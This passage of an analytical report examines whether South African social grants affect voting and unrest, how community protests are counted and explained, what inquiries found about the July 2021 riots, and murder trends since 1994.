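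South Africa does not fit the main finding about votes very well. Leila Patel and Yolanda Sadie of the University of Johannesburg helped run five national surveys between 2017 and 2023 and described them in *Over 26-million South Africans get a social grant* (The Conversation, 2024). Receiving a grant did not affect which party people chose in any of the surveys. Until 2020, however, recipients who feared losing their grant under another party were more likely to support the ANC.

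By 2023 this fear no longer made a difference. In that year's survey of 3,511 people, 53% of grant recipients leaned towards an opposition party, up from 26% in 2020. Patel and Sadie suggest that the SRD grant brought in younger people with no loyalty to the ANC. Opposition parties had also come to support grants, so recipients had less reason to think a change of government would cost them money.

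The rise from 26% to 53% is by itself weak evidence about the effect of grants, because the ANC was losing support among other voters too. Estimating that effect would require subtracting the change among people without grants, as in difference-in-differences. The surveys are evidence against Moeletsi Mbeki's view that the government could use welfare spending to keep poor voters. In 2023, 55% of respondents said they had chosen a party because it would create jobs, and 44% because it would pay social grants.

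Grants no longer tie people to one party, which may help stability. Recipients who expect to be paid whoever wins have less to fear from an orderly change of government.

### Do governments pay people who riot?

Governments may also use grants to calm people down. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in 1971 that welfare in the United States grew in the 1960s in response to riots in the cities. Researchers linked to Koç University in Istanbul have since looked for the same pattern elsewhere.

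In *The politics of social assistance in South Africa* (2021), Erdem Yörük and Alper Gençer studied who received the child support grant. They used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic changed the odds of receiving it, holding the others constant. The grant was much more common among ANC supporters who did not protest and among non-supporters who did. It was also more common among people who joined violent protests. Yörük and Gençer concluded that the government used the grant both to win votes and to contain unrest.

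The government probably could not do this person by person, because ballots are secret and any caregiver who passes the means test is entitled to the grant. Local politicians might help some people apply, or SASSA might sign up more people in areas with unrest. But poverty could also produce much of this pattern, since poor parents qualify for the grant and often live in the places where people protest. A regression can adjust for poverty only as well as the survey measures it.

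In an earlier master's thesis, *Politics of social assistance provision*, Gençer (2019) tried to deal with this with an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the number of protests but can affect the number of grants only through those protests. If places with more protests for that reason also have more grants, the protests are probably the cause. Gençer found that more protests led to more grant recipients in South Africa. The result depends on how good the instrument is, and good ones are rare here. A factory closure, for example, would be a poor instrument because it may set off protests but also makes more families poor enough to qualify for grants.

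*The squeaky wheel gets the grease* (Çemen and Yörük, 2022) covers 54 countries between 2002 and 2015. Each additional riot was associated with social assistance coverage about 0.8 percentage points higher one or two years later. General strikes, peaceful anti-government demonstrations and unemployment had no clear effect. Governments therefore did not seem to expand assistance simply because more people were out of work.

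Çemen and Yörük's estimates for riots were similar in emerging markets (0.85) and in the older members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries (0.89), though the OECD estimate is less certain because that group had only 17 countries. These figures do not really support their argument that riots matter more in emerging markets, where the relationship was statistically significant.

Their model also does not give each country its own starting level, so some of the relationship may come from lasting differences between countries. For example, a large, unequal country may always have had both more riots and wider coverage than a small, quiet one. But the riots came before the wider coverage, which supports their argument. The difference between riots and peaceful protest also supports it, though it suggests that rioting achieves more than protesting peacefully.

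### Why a correlation cannot show whether grants keep the peace

If governments respond to riots by paying grants, places with more grants may have more riots even if the grants reduce rioting. This is reverse causation, because the riots would be partly causing the grants.

Grants can reduce riots and still be correlated with more of them, because governments may give more grants where they expect unrest. In a hypothetical pair of towns, the first would have ten riots next year without new grants. The government is alarmed and signs up thousands of people, and the town has six riots. The second town would have two riots, so the government does nothing and the town has two. At the end of the year, the first town has more grants and three times as many riots as the second, even though the grants prevented four.

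The error can also make grants seem to reduce unrest when they don't. If officials find it easier to register people in peaceful places, those places will have more grants even if the grants do nothing to keep them peaceful.

The SRD grant lapsed in April 2021, riots broke out that July, and the government then brought the grant back. These dates alone cannot show whether losing the grant caused the riots, the riots won it back, or both, because a third wave of COVID-19 and the jailing of Jacob Zuma came at about the same time.

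A lottery best avoids this problem, because the government then cannot choose places according to how restless they are. In the Philippines, Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston studied an experiment that gave cash to poor families in randomly chosen villages. Those villages had fewer clashes between insurgents and the army than the others. In Niger, Patrick Premand and Dominic Rohner found that villages that received cash had somewhat more attacks for a time, mostly by foreign armed groups, which may have wanted to sabotage a successful government programme. Both countries had insurgencies, so neither experiment is a close guide to riots in a South African township.

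### Evidence from India and Latin America

The studies closest to the South African question are by Patricia Justino, an economist who works on conflict. Her paper *Carrot or stick* compares transfers with policing as ways to reduce unrest in Indian states. The model allowed unrest, transfers and policing to affect one another. Such models usually rely on past values, on the reasoning that this year's riots cannot have caused last year's spending. Over the medium term, transfers reduced unrest more than policing did, and at a lower cost. Policing worked only briefly, and Justino warns that it may cause more discontent later.

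A larger study, *Civil Unrest and Government Transfers in India* (2015), covered riots and government spending in India's 16 largest states from 1960 to 2011. *Do Government Transfers Reduce Conflict?*, a summary of the research, reports that spending on social services significantly reduced riots. This spending includes schools and clinics, so the finding does not show that a monthly cash payment would have the same effect.

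Justino and Martorano (2018), in *Welfare Spending and Political Conflict in Latin America, 1970-2010*, found that welfare spending substantially reduced political conflict in 12 countries. The effect was stronger where inequality also fell and trust in other people and in institutions grew. The link with inequality fits relative deprivation theory.

These results make it more likely that grants reduce political violence in South Africa, but they are less reliable than evidence from grants assigned by lottery. Past spending is a reliable guide only if governments do not anticipate unrest. A state government that expects riots next year may raise spending now, and the model would then understate how much the spending helped. If a government spends more because its economy is doing well, the spending could look more effective than it is. Many Latin American countries were also moving from military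 rule to democracy during those forty years, which changed both welfare and conflict.

No study has directly tested whether social grants reduce unrest in South Africa, but researchers could attempt one. Between 2003 and 2012 the government raised the age limit for the child support grant in steps, so some children qualified and others only slightly older did not. A study could compare protests in areas where many families gained with protests in areas where few did.

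In April 2022, a check of applicants' bank accounts cut the number of people approved for the SRD grant by more than half. No riots on the scale of July 2021 followed, which counts a little against the idea that South Africa stays peaceful only because the state pays people. But people lost the grant one at a time, through messages about their own applications, and they could appeal. The older grants, which are worth far more to most poor households, continued as before, and by October the government was paying the SRD grant to 7.5 million people again.

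## Who protests in South Africa and about what

Between 2005 and 2017, South Africa had an average of three or four community protests a day. In a community protest, residents make collective demands on behalf of their area, often by marching to a municipal office or blocking a road with burning tyres. Journalists usually call these "service delivery protests" because most concern water, electricity, housing or other public services. Many of the protesters have no job, but jobs are usually not their main demand.

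### Four ways to count protests

The police log every crowd incident that their public order units deal with, including sports events. In *Frequency and turmoil* (2018), Alexander, Runciman and colleagues at the University of Johannesburg analysed a large sample of 156,230 such records from 1997 to 2013. They estimated that 43% of the incidents were protests and that 22% of those were community protests:

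156,230 × 0.43 × 0.22 ≈ 14,800

Anyone who takes the police total as the number of community protests is therefore more than ten times too high.

The university team also keeps its own database of community protests reported in the news. Municipal IQ, a private research company, counts only protests of more than 100 people against municipalities, about matters for which local government is or seems to be responsible. ACLED, an international project that monitors conflict, records protests and riots of any size on any subject. The table shows how each source would count residents blocking a road for three days because their taps are dry, if reporters and police record it each day.

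| Count | 500 people for three days | 80 people for three days |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 3 |
| University of Johannesburg | 3 | 3 |
| ACLED | 3 | 3 |
| Municipal IQ | 1 | 0 |

News reports miss most protests. From 2005 to 2013, the university team found 2,054 community protests in the media and estimated that the police had recorded just under 8,700. Reporters were more likely to cover large or disorderly protests and those in the two provinces with the most newsrooms.

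Still, the media and police figures rose and fell together, so the media figures are a fair guide to the trend. The university's count rose from 106 in 2005 to a peak of 471 in 2012, then fell to between 320 and 380 a year until 2017. ACLED's count jumped more sharply in 2012, probably because ACLED began collecting reports as events happened.

Municipal IQ's count was 82 in 2011, according to HeraldLIVE's *Service delivery protests are on the rise this year, warn experts* (2019), and peaked at 237 in 2018, according to Daily Maverick (2024). It dropped in 2020 and 2021, when the government banned gatherings because of COVID-19, and rose again in 2022. In Daily Investor's *Social unrest warning for South Africa*, Standard Bank's chief economist put the 2025 figure at 229, the second-highest on record, probably using Municipal IQ's count. In Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg,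 the number rose from 51 in the year to March 2025 to 82 in the year to March 2026.

Protests have not risen and fallen with unemployment. The university's count of protests rose by more than half between 2005 and 2008, while unemployment was falling. Municipal IQ counted few protests when unemployment reached a record high at the end of 2021, although the ban on gatherings makes that year a poor test.

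The counts also differ on violence. BusinessLIVE's *Service protests are on the rise — and are increasingly violent* (2018) reported that Municipal IQ classed 94% of the protests it recorded in early 2018 as violent, compared with 76% since 2004. Alexander and colleagues put the share at about 43% since 2010. They call a protest violent only if somebody was hurt or somebody else's property was damaged, and their 43% includes protests at which only the police used force. They class a roadblock with no injuries or damage as "disruptive". In 2016, disruptive and violent protests together made up 82% of their count, close to Municipal IQ's 86% for violent ones. Municipal IQ had not published its definition, but it seems to treat many roadblocks as violence.

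### What people demand

The Gauteng Department of Cooperative Governance and Traditional Affairs' *Response to Legislature Question 5.COGTA143* (2026) breaks down by issue the 282 major protests that Municipal IQ recorded in the province over five years. Electricity featured in 48% of them and water in 26%. Sanitation, housing, roads and refuse collection each featured in 4% to 6%, and complaints about councillors or governance featured in fewer than 1%.

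Jobs are not on the list, but protesters may still have demanded them. Municipal IQ leaves out protests about matters outside local government's responsibilities, so it would probably not count a crowd demanding work at a mine. The university's definition covers protests by residents over any demand.

Changes over time are better evidence that services matter. allAfrica reported that power cuts and water shortages set off every service delivery protest that Municipal IQ recorded in April 2023, but only 24% of those in May 2024. By then the electricity company had suspended its rolling blackouts, while unemployment had barely changed. But May 2024 was unusual because a national election was due. Some protesters tried to stop the election, saying that nobody should vote until they had services.

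### A rebellion of the poor

Peter Alexander, the sociologist who leads the Johannesburg team, gave these protests their best-known name in *Rebellion of the poor* (2010). The paper describes a movement of local protests against poor services and corrupt, uncaring councillors, which in some places came close to insurrection. In 2009, he and his colleagues visited five towns and townships between a few days and about a month after protests there. He concluded that a "new generation of fighters" had joined in, especially unemployed young people but also school students.

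Earlier case studies that Alexander reviewed found much the same. In 2004 unemployed people and teenagers calling themselves "Concerned Youth Groups" led protests in Phumelela, a municipality of three small towns in the Free State province. In 2005 residents of Phomolong, a township in a declining mining area of the same province, marched with the buckets they had to use as toilets and blocked the streets. Blocking roads lets unemployed people, who cannot strike, stop others from working. In Phomolong, people with jobs elsewhere could not get to work, and schools closed for a month.

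To find out whether unemployed people are more likely to protest, however, researchers have to compare protesters with people who stayed at home. Fieldwork at protests is not enough, because most South Africans of working age have no paid work, and the share is probably even higher in the townships and shack settlements where most protests take place. Even a crowd of residents picked at random would be mostly jobless, especially on a weekday morning, when many of those with jobs would be at work.

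### What surveys find about protesters

*Participation in (non)violent protests and associated psychosocial factors* (Swart, Day and colleagues, 2020) compares three groups of people from a national Afrobarometer survey from 2011. In the first group, 142 people had joined a demonstration or march in the past year without using violence. Another 51 had joined one and had also used force or violence for a political cause, and 1,773 had done neither.

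The table gives odds ratios, which show how much each characteristic multiplies the odds of protesting when the others stay the same. A ratio of 2 means the odds double, and a ratio of 0.5 means they halve. An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

| Characteristic | Peaceful protest compared with none | Violent protest compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Black rather than another race | 2.8 | 6.0 |
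| Finished secondary school | 1.7 | 0.6* |
| One point poorer on a five-point scale | 1.3* | 1.4 |
| One step more active in a local organisation | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| One point more convinced that officials are corrupt | 1.2* | 2.6 |
| One point happier with public services | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| One point happier with the government's handling of the economy | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Age made no clear difference to either kind of protest, which counts against the idea that young people lead the rebellion. Membership of an organisation made a large difference, and mattered more than poverty. The odds of violent protest were about 2.6 times as high with each step up the membership scale, so they were nearly seven times as high for an active member, who is two steps above a non-member. This fits the mobilisation account, in which people protest because somebody organises them.

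Swart and colleagues did not include whether people had a job. Their closest measure was a question about the government's record on the economy, which covered job creation, prices and living standards. Violent protesters were happier with that record than similar people who had not protested. This does not fit well with the idea that anger about unemployment drives violence, but the result is weak because it comes from only 51 people. The survey also asked about every kind of demonstration, including union marches, where most participants have jobs.

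*Minding the Protest* (Bohler-Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2017) analysed a larger survey of 3,079 people aged 16 and over. It covered their employment and their opinions of protest, but not whether they had taken part in one. Employed and unemployed people did not clearly differ in how favourably they viewed peaceful, disruptive or violent protest. Age made no clear difference either. People in urban shack settlements were more favourable to violence than those in formal urban areas, so where people live may matter more than whether they work.

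Unemployed young people could still be the ones who take part, since people often approve of protests they never join. But the evidence that they lead these protests comes mainly from fieldwork, and the surveys do little to support it.

### Where protests happen

De Juan and Wegner (2019), in *Social Inequality, State-centered Grievances, and Protest*, compared police records of protests with census data on public services and found more protest where access to services was more unequal between social groups. They argue that unequal services make people trust the state less and so become readier to protest, and they tested this explanation with a survey of 27,000 people.

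In the doctoral thesis *Investigating the relationship between inequality and conflict*, Jacobs (2026) combined national protest data with the census and found that protests against the government were more likely in areas with higher inequality. The finding fits the relative deprivation account, in which people compare themselves with others nearby, so a family without a tap may mind more if the next suburb has swimming pools.

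Neither result is about unemployment itself. An area can be very unequal because half its residents have no work, or because some have much better jobs than others. Area figures also cannot show which residents protested, for the same reason that German district returns could not show who voted Nazi.

The strongest evidence on cause comes from close elections. South Africa has about 4,000 wards, which each elect one councillor. In *Dominance and Dissent*, Jävervall (2024) compared wards that the governing ANC had barely won with wards it had barely lost, a method called regression discontinuity. Such wards should be alike in most other ways, so a later difference in unrest is probably due to who won. The study used about 14,000 protests and riots in ACLED's data from 1997 to 2021.

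The chance of a riot was about 12% in wards the ANC had just lost and about 5% in wards it had just won. Peaceful protest differed little between them. The gap in riots was largest for riots about services and grew the longer the councillor stayed in office.

ANC councillors may have listened more to residents, or got more help from an ANC government. But the party may also have neglected wards that chose the opposition, in which case electing ANC councillors everywhere would not have reduced riots by 60%. The result applies only to closely contested wards, and the ANC won many others easily.

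Jävervall also found that the councillor's party made much less difference to rioting in areas with the Community Work Programme, which gives part-time public work to unemployed people. Jävervall thinks the programme made idle people in opposition areas less likely to riot, as the opportunity-cost account predicts. But the government did not choose the areas at random, and the programme also brought money and official attention. It may have reduced riots even if unemployment did not cause them.

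### Brokers and organisers

Protests that look spontaneous often have an organiser. The political scientist Sarah Lockwood has studied "protest brokers", local people who link those who want a protest with residents who might join one. Brokers know which complaint will bring residents onto the street and whom they trust, which a politician or activist from outside may not. They can also call a meeting and persuade people that their neighbours will come too.

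This could explain why a township with dry taps stays quiet while a similar one nearby blocks the highway. It also means a protest can serve two purposes. In Phomolong, residents had real complaints about toilets and housing, but the demand to remove their councillor may have come from his rivals inside the ANC. The protest died down only after he had gone.

Some observers call South Africa's community protests "popcorn protests" because they flare up suddenly and soon stop. *Character and social organisation of community protests in South Africa* (2025), which draws on interviews and group discussions with activists, disputes the comparison. The protests were short, but the groups behind them lasted and did much of their work before and after each protest.

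### Why people complain to the municipality

Municipal councils are responsible for water, electricity, sanitation, refuse collection and local roads, and they send residents the bills. Stats SA's *A 20-year snapshot of municipal finances* shows that only 26.2% of municipal revenue came from central government in 2025, and much of the rest came from service charges and property rates. Councillors are also much easier to reach than ministers. A ward has around 12,000 residents, who can often find out where their councillor lives.

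Water is also easier to demand than work. A municipality can send a tanker the same afternoon, and everyone can see whether it arrives. No councillor can create jobs for a third of the labour force, and if a council has ten jobs to offer, residents are more likely to compete for them than to march together. Even the Unemployed People's Movement, a small group in the Eastern Cape town of Makhanda, is best known for suing over the town's failing services. In 2020 it won a court order to dissolve the council, but the provincial government appealed.

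Often the municipality is only partly to blame. In July 2026 residents of Ratanda, a township south-east of Johannesburg, protested about water cuts. The protest led to loss of life, and people set fire to the mayor's property, according to SAnews' *SALGA condemns violent service delivery protests in Lesedi Local Municipality* (2026). The regional water company had reportedly reduced the municipality's supply to collect debt. *The misnomer of ‘service delivery protests’ in South Africa* (2026) argues that the label makes such cases harder to understand because it does not identify which service failed or who was responsible for providing it.

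Unemployment probably contributes to these failures indirectly. Households without a wage struggle to pay their municipal bills, and a municipality that collects too little cannot pay its suppliers or repair its pipes. Mismanagement and corruption also contribute. *Bronkhorstspruit crisis highlights SA’s water service failures* (Bega, 2026) reports that 107 of the 144 authorities that supply water are in a poor or critical state. A protest about a dry tap may stem partly from unemployment even if nobody there mentions jobs.

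### Does protest work?

Some scholars see protest as a normal way for people in poor areas to deal with the state. The political scientist Susan Booysen, whose research Alexander reviewed, found that people used protest alongside voting and still believed the ANC was the party best able to provide services. On this view, people who block a road are in effect petitioning the municipality to do its job, and they accept its right to govern them.

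Protesters have won some clear victories. Residents of Khutsong, a township west of Johannesburg, fought for years against the transfer of their area from Gauteng to a poorer province. They marched, rioted, boycotted an election and went to court, and in 2009 the government gave in. In Phumelela, the 2004 protests led to the removal of unpopular officials and brought help from national departments.

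But eighteen months later, living conditions in Phumelela's townships still had not improved much, and the officials had moved to equal or better posts. Protest seems more likely to get officials moved than to improve living conditions, which would help explain why the same places protest repeatedly.

More people have also come to see disruptive and violent protest as successful. Between a 1995 survey and a later one by Bohler-Muller and colleagues, the share of people who called peaceful protest successful fell from 61% to 46%, while the share rose from 14% to 29% for disruptive protest and from 8% to 21% for violent protest. Most people still disapproved of disruptive and violent protest. According to the HSRC's *Batho Pele*, a summary of national surveys from 2007 to 2020, confidence in how municipalities consult people and handle complaints steadily declined.

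Protest therefore does get officials to respond. If they ignore a letter but respond to a burning barricade, residents learn to protest without writing first. But this increases political violence, and people sometimes die. Protest has done much less to threaten the constitutional order, because most protesters want something from the state and are not trying to overthrow it.

### Why the protests have stayed local

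Links between local protests have grown very little since 2010, when Alexander expected them to grow, although the number of protests has risen. In the 1980s, by contrast, the United Democratic Front brought hundreds of township groups into a national movement against apartheid, a common enemy that no municipality could remove. After 1994 many of the groups' leaders went into the ANC or the government.

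Today's complaints are easier to settle one at a time. When the electricity comes back in one township, its residents have little reason to keep marching for the next township, and the government can calm a town by replacing its councillor. Communities also compete for the same money. People in Phomolong thought the municipality favoured the area's main town, and complained that jobs were going to migrants from Lesotho.

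Brokers may also keep protests local. Their influence depends on knowing a particular neighbourhood, and they may have none in the next town. If a broker works for an ANC politician who wants a rival's seat, neither of them gains from a national revolt against the ANC. The trade unions have the money and offices to run a national campaign, but their members have jobs, and the largest union federation is allied with the ANC.

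Students managed to protest across the country in 2015, but they had advantages that unemployed people lack. They faced similar fee increases at nearly every university, they were already together on campus, and the president could grant their demand in one announcement, which he did.

Some groups have cooperated within cities. In October 2026, civic groups in the Joburg Crisis Alliance held their tenth summit and urged voters to choose only candidates who would fix Johannesburg (Thorne 2026, *Only choose the candidates who will fix Joburg*). They were trying to change the city's government through an election, not to build a national protest movement.

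The most widespread recent campaign targets migrants. On 30 June 2026 people demonstrated against illegal immigration in about 100 places, according to ACLED's *Are demonstrations in South Africa turning increasingly violent?* (2026). The group March and March set the date and made a single national demand, which protests about services have lacked. Even so, community groups and residents organised about two thirds of the demonstrations that followed in July.

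## What inquiries found about the July 2021 riots

In July 2021, riots in two South African provinces killed about 354 people in less than two weeks, making them the deadliest unrest since apartheid ended. They began after former president Jacob Zuma went to prison, when unemployment was near a record and the government had stopped paying the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant. Two official inquiries concluded that people had planned at least part of the violence, but neither identified the planners.

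### From the grant's lapse to its return

In the SRD grant's first year, the government approved just over six million people for it. The grant expired on 30 April 2021. On 28 June, as COVID-19 cases rose, the government tightened the lockdown, banning alcohol sales and restricting gatherings and travel.

The next day the Constitutional Court, South Africa's highest, sentenced Zuma to 15 months in prison for contempt because he had defied its order to appear before an inquiry into corruption during his presidency. Supporters, some of them armed, gathered at his home in Nkandla, in rural KwaZulu-Natal. He went to prison on the night of 7 July.

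Over the next few days, protesters blocked the main highways around Durban and burned trucks. Crowds then looted malls and shops across KwaZulu-Natal and in Gauteng. Arsonists set fire to factories and warehouses, including a chemical store near Durban that burned for more than ten days and polluted a nearby river. President Cyril Ramaphosa sent in 2,500 soldiers on 12 July and authorised 25,000 within days. The unrest was under control by about 17 July, according to the South African Police Service's *July 2021 Unrest Expert Panel Commission Report* (2023).

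On 25 July, Ramaphosa eased the lockdown and announced that the grant would return (Daily Maverick, *South Africa Unveils Post-Riot Relief, Eases Virus Lockdown*, 2021). The social development minister, Lindiwe Zulu, said that everyone had to apply again, that the first payments would come in the last week of August, and that nobody would be paid for May, June or July (*Re-introduction of special COVID-19 SRD grant*).

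Most of the deaths occurred between 12 and 14 July. Police, private guards and residents shot some people, and others died in stampedes. In Phoenix, a mainly Indian suburb of Durban, residents set up roadblocks when the police failed to appear, and some residents attacked and killed Black people.

The commonly cited figure of R50 billion in damage comes from a property owners' association, which was estimating lost output rather than the cost of repairs. Sasria, the state company that insures against riots, received claims of R32 billion. It had about R10 billion, so the Treasury provided the other R22 billion.

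### What the two inquiries found

In August 2021, Ramaphosa appointed an expert panel, led by the political scientist Sandy Africa, to review how the state had responded. The panel found that the intelligence services had failed to anticipate or disrupt planned violence, that the police were unprepared for it, and that the cabinet had to take overall responsibility. It also found that conflict within the governing ANC had contributed to the unrest, and warned that the poverty and joblessness behind it remained.

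The South African Human Rights Commission, an independent body created by the constitution, held a broader inquiry, with 54 witnesses and more than 120 written submissions. Its report, *July's People* (SAHRC, 2024), called the unrest "orchestrated". Attackers had blocked highways, disconnected alarms before burning warehouses, damaged communications at Durban's port, and blown up cash machines and taken them away. The Commission thought this took money and planning, but it could not name the organisers or say whether they wanted political power, profit or both.

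It divided the people involved into two groups. "Primary actors" carried out the arson and sabotage and encouraged others to loot, while "secondary actors" came to take what they could. The terms came from Tshidi Madibakwana, a community leader in Soweto, who said that others would learn from WhatsApp messages that an organised group had hit a mall, then go to see what was left. In Alexandra, a poor township in Johannesburg, looters took food, nappies and clothes, but also large appliances and expensive trainers.

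This division allowed the Commission to call the unrest orchestrated and still name unemployment among its conditions. Ebrahim Patel, then the trade minister, told the hearings that somebody had lit a match and thrown it on "dry tinder", meaning communities with severe unemployment and poverty. Lindiwe Zulu said people are easier to mobilise when they feel they have very little to lose. Her explanation combines the opportunity-cost and mobilisation accounts of unrest, with poverty making people more willing to take part when an organiser mobilises them.

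The Commission found that social and economic conditions were a major factor in the spread and scale of the unrest but "not the cause". This is confusing, because unrest can need both a trigger and conditions that let it grow. The Commission seems to have meant that poverty did not start the riots. But if the organisers needed poor and frustrated people to draw such large crowds, poverty was one of the causes in the ordinary sense of the word.

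### The questions the Commission left open

The Commission's account of Zuma's role is harder to defend. In its summary, the Commission said it found no evidence linking the unrest to his imprisonment, but in a later chapter it found it probable that the orchestration was "politically linked". Rebecca Davis, in *How the reports into the July 2021 unrest let South Africa down*, called the first finding ludicrous. She pointed out that the Commission had heard about pro-Zuma slogans painted on damaged buildings, and had been told by the former national police commissioner that the court's judgment triggered the unrest. The Commission also said nothing about the social media posts of Zuma's daughter Duduzile, who had repeatedly invoked violence.

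Davis also objected that the Commission had left the police and prosecutors to find out who was responsible and how people died. The Commission lacked the evidence to name organisers, and accusing people without proof could have damaged later trials. But that does not explain why it dismissed a link to Zuma's imprisonment when its own witnesses had given evidence of one.

### Why KwaZulu-Natal and Gauteng

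Inquiries and witnesses offered three main explanations for the riots: political instigation, hunger and joblessness, and the collapse of policing. A good explanation should account for both when and where the riots happened.

Political instigation fits the timing, because the violence began within days of Zuma's imprisonment. It also fits the places. KwaZulu-Natal is Zuma's home province and had 80% of the business losses reported by Sasria, while Gauteng had 20%. They had about 19% and 26% of the population, so the losses per resident were about five and a half times as high in KwaZulu-Natal:

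(80 ÷ 19.1) ÷ (20 ÷ 26.3) ≈ 5.5

In Gauteng, witnesses said messages about looting had spread through workers' hostels, where many men from KwaZulu-Natal live. On 9 July, members of a WhatsApp group called "EthekwiniShutdown", named after Durban's municipality, complained that Zuma had been jailed and his allies in the ANC suspended. Members also told people where to meet and urged them to close the highways.

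Not everyone who took part was acting for Zuma, however. The intelligence services had been warning of trouble since December 2020, and some of the groups they were watching had other aims, such as driving out foreign truck drivers. When Daily Maverick's reporters visited the two provinces soon after the riots, almost nobody mentioned Zuma to them. One would expect this if his supporters started the violence and thousands of others used the opportunity to steal.

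Joblessness alone does not explain where the riots occurred. In the second quarter of 2021, the official unemployment rate was 47.1% in the Eastern Cape, compared with 34.4% nationally, according to BusinessTech's *Unemployment rates in South Africa’s major metros* (2021). Recent job losses don't explain it either. BusinessTech's *The areas in South Africa where more people are unemployed than working* reported that between the first and second quarters, employment fell by 66,000 in the Eastern Cape, 57,000 in the Northern Cape and 53,000 in the Western Cape, but by only 8,000 in KwaZulu-Natal, and rose by 22,000 in Gauteng.

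The Eastern Cape's two large cities and Cape Town, in the Western Cape, all have poor townships, but none of them had looting on the scale of the July 2021 riots. The Eastern Cape's relative calm is therefore hard to explain only by the fact that many of its unemployed live in rural areas with few malls to loot.

Still, nationwide hardship can help cause riots in one part of a country. In a Gauteng survey from 2020 and 2021, 52% of respondents reported food insecurity and 18% had lost a job since the start of the pandemic. A call to loot might have drawn far fewer people if most residents had been well fed and had jobs to lose. We can't test this by comparing provinces, because no province had both the same instigation and low unemployment.

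Weak policing helps explain why the looting went on for so long. The SAHRC found that law and order had broken down completely in the affected areas for at least five days. Security officials had ignored early warnings, and the president's National Security Council had not been doing its job. In Alexandra, looters returned to the same shops two or three times while outnumbered police officers watched. A resident said the looting stopped only when soldiers arrived, though by then there was probably also less left to steal.

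The police were short of staff in other provinces too, so understaffing does not explain where the riots began. Some business leaders in KwaZulu-Natal said politicians had told them that officers were ordered to "stand down". Such an order would explain more, but the claim was hearsay.

The three explanations together account for the riots better than any one alone. Zuma's imprisonment and the people who exploited it probably explain when and in which provinces the riots happened. Poverty probably increased the number of looters, and the failure of the police allowed the looting to continue for several days.

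### What the grant's lapse can and cannot show

The riots broke out while the SRD grant was suspended. Most of its recipients had been men aged 18 to 35, so the suspension took money from the group that people most often associate with riots. The timing also seems to support Moeletsi Mbeki's prediction that South Africans would revolt when the social grants ran out, although the government kept paying the older and much larger grants throughout.

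The lapse of the grant does not explain where the riots happened, because people in all nine provinces lost it on the same day. It does not fit the timing closely either, since the riots started about ten weeks later. Families may have used up their savings and credit in those weeks, but then one would expect trouble to build gradually in many places, not to break out within days of a politician's imprisonment.

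The tighter lockdown began less than two weeks before the riots and also cost some people their income. The ANC's internal conflict was at its height too, so the dates alone do not show what effect losing the grant had.

A better test would compare equally poor neighbourhoods within the two provinces. If there was more looting where more people had lost the grant, the lapse probably made the riots worse. Researchers would have to account for how close each neighbourhood was to malls, highways and hostels, which could also affect looting.

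The riots probably also sped up the return of the grant, which some ministers already wanted. Ramaphosa announced its return in a speech about relief after the violence, and governments in other countries have often expanded social assistance after riots. But Zulu said she had repeatedly discussed an extension with other departments, and the pandemic was still a good reason for one.

The grant cost R24 billion in its first year, or about R2 billion a month, so paying it from May to July would have cost roughly R6 billion, little more than a quarter of what the Treasury later had to give Sasria. Nobody knows whether the payments would have prevented much of the looting. If they would have, this comparison would be a good argument for the grant.

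### How many jobs the riots cost

Common estimates of the job losses range from 150,000 to two million because they count different things. The lowest is the property owners' estimate of jobs "at risk", not of jobs lost. The highest includes jobs "affected" as well as lost, which could cover a shop worker who missed a few shifts. About 14.9 million South Africans had work in mid-2021, so two million would have been more than one in eight of them.

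The SAHRC said that 330,000 people in KwaZulu-Natal and Gauteng lost their jobs because of the unrest. This figure seems to come from Stats SA's labour force survey, which found about 660,000 fewer people employed nationally in the third quarter of 2021 than in the second. The two provinces accounted for about half of the fall.

But the other half happened in provinces with little or no rioting, so something else was also destroying jobs, probably the lockdown. The seven other provinces had 54.6% of the population and lost about 330,000 jobs. If KwaZulu-Natal and Gauteng, with 45.4%, had lost jobs at the same rate, they would have lost

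330,000 × (45.4 ÷ 54.6) ≈ 274,000

On this rough comparison, the riots eliminated about 56,000 jobs in the two provinces. The figure could be far too low if damage to highways and warehouses also led to job losses elsewhere. It could also be too high, because Gauteng has a larger share of the country's jobs than of its people. The 330,000 figure is therefore a poor estimate of the jobs lost because of the riots.

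Much of the harm fell on poor areas. About a quarter of the affected businesses did not reopen, and some township residents had to travel to other suburbs to buy food or withdraw cash.

### Prosecutions and police reform

Police arrested at least 3,400 people, according to SAHRC's *July unrest fuelled by politics*. Madibakwana told the Commission that those arrested, injured or killed were the secondary looters, not the organisers. Officers later searched homes in townships and confiscated goods people had no receipts for, including half-used bags of maize meal, which they destroyed.

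Prosecutors have had less success with instigators. Daily Maverick's *SA Human Rights Commission finds violent July 2021 riots stoked by agitators* noted that one man received a 12-year sentence for incitement. Prosecutors withdrew several other incitement cases, partly because they needed help from foreign authorities to get evidence from social media companies. In January 2025 they charged Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla, the former president's daughter, with inciting terrorism and public violence. She pleaded not guilty when her trial opened that November.

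Zuma left prison on medical parole after two months and later led a new party into elections. The riots were a very severe outbreak of political violence, but the court's judgment stood, the government stayed in power, and the constitutional order survived.

The ministers of defence and state security, the head of the intelligence agency and the national police commissioner all lost or left their posts after the riots. The South African Police Service's *Police on report released on National Investigative Hearing into July Unrest* described progress in filling critical posts. The SAHRC made 28 recommendations that required action and later published an update on what the state had done about them. In 2025, Ramaphosa signed a law to split the intelligence agency into domestic and foreign services.

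More staff will not help much if the police leadership is still divided. The Commission found that a bad relationship between the police minister and the national commissioner weakened the response in 2021. In July 2025 the police chief of KwaZulu-Natal publicly accused a later police minister, Senzo Mchunu, of interfering in investigations and having links to criminals. Mchunu denied the accusations, and Ramaphosa put him on leave and appointed a judicial inquiry.

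## Violence that is not aimed at the state

The July 2021 riots in South Africa killed about 354 people. The police recorded 5,590 murders from July to September 2026, according to SAnews' *SAPS records decline in most violent crime categories* (2026). That is about 61 a day, or roughly the riots' death toll every six days. Few of these murders had a political aim, so most count as everyday violence.

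### Murder since 1994

South Africa was already very violent under apartheid. Daily Maverick reported that the murder rate in the areas the police then covered had been above 20 per 100,000 people since at least the 1970s and peaked at about 78 in 1993. Police figures left out the homelands until 1994, so comparisons with earlier years are rough.

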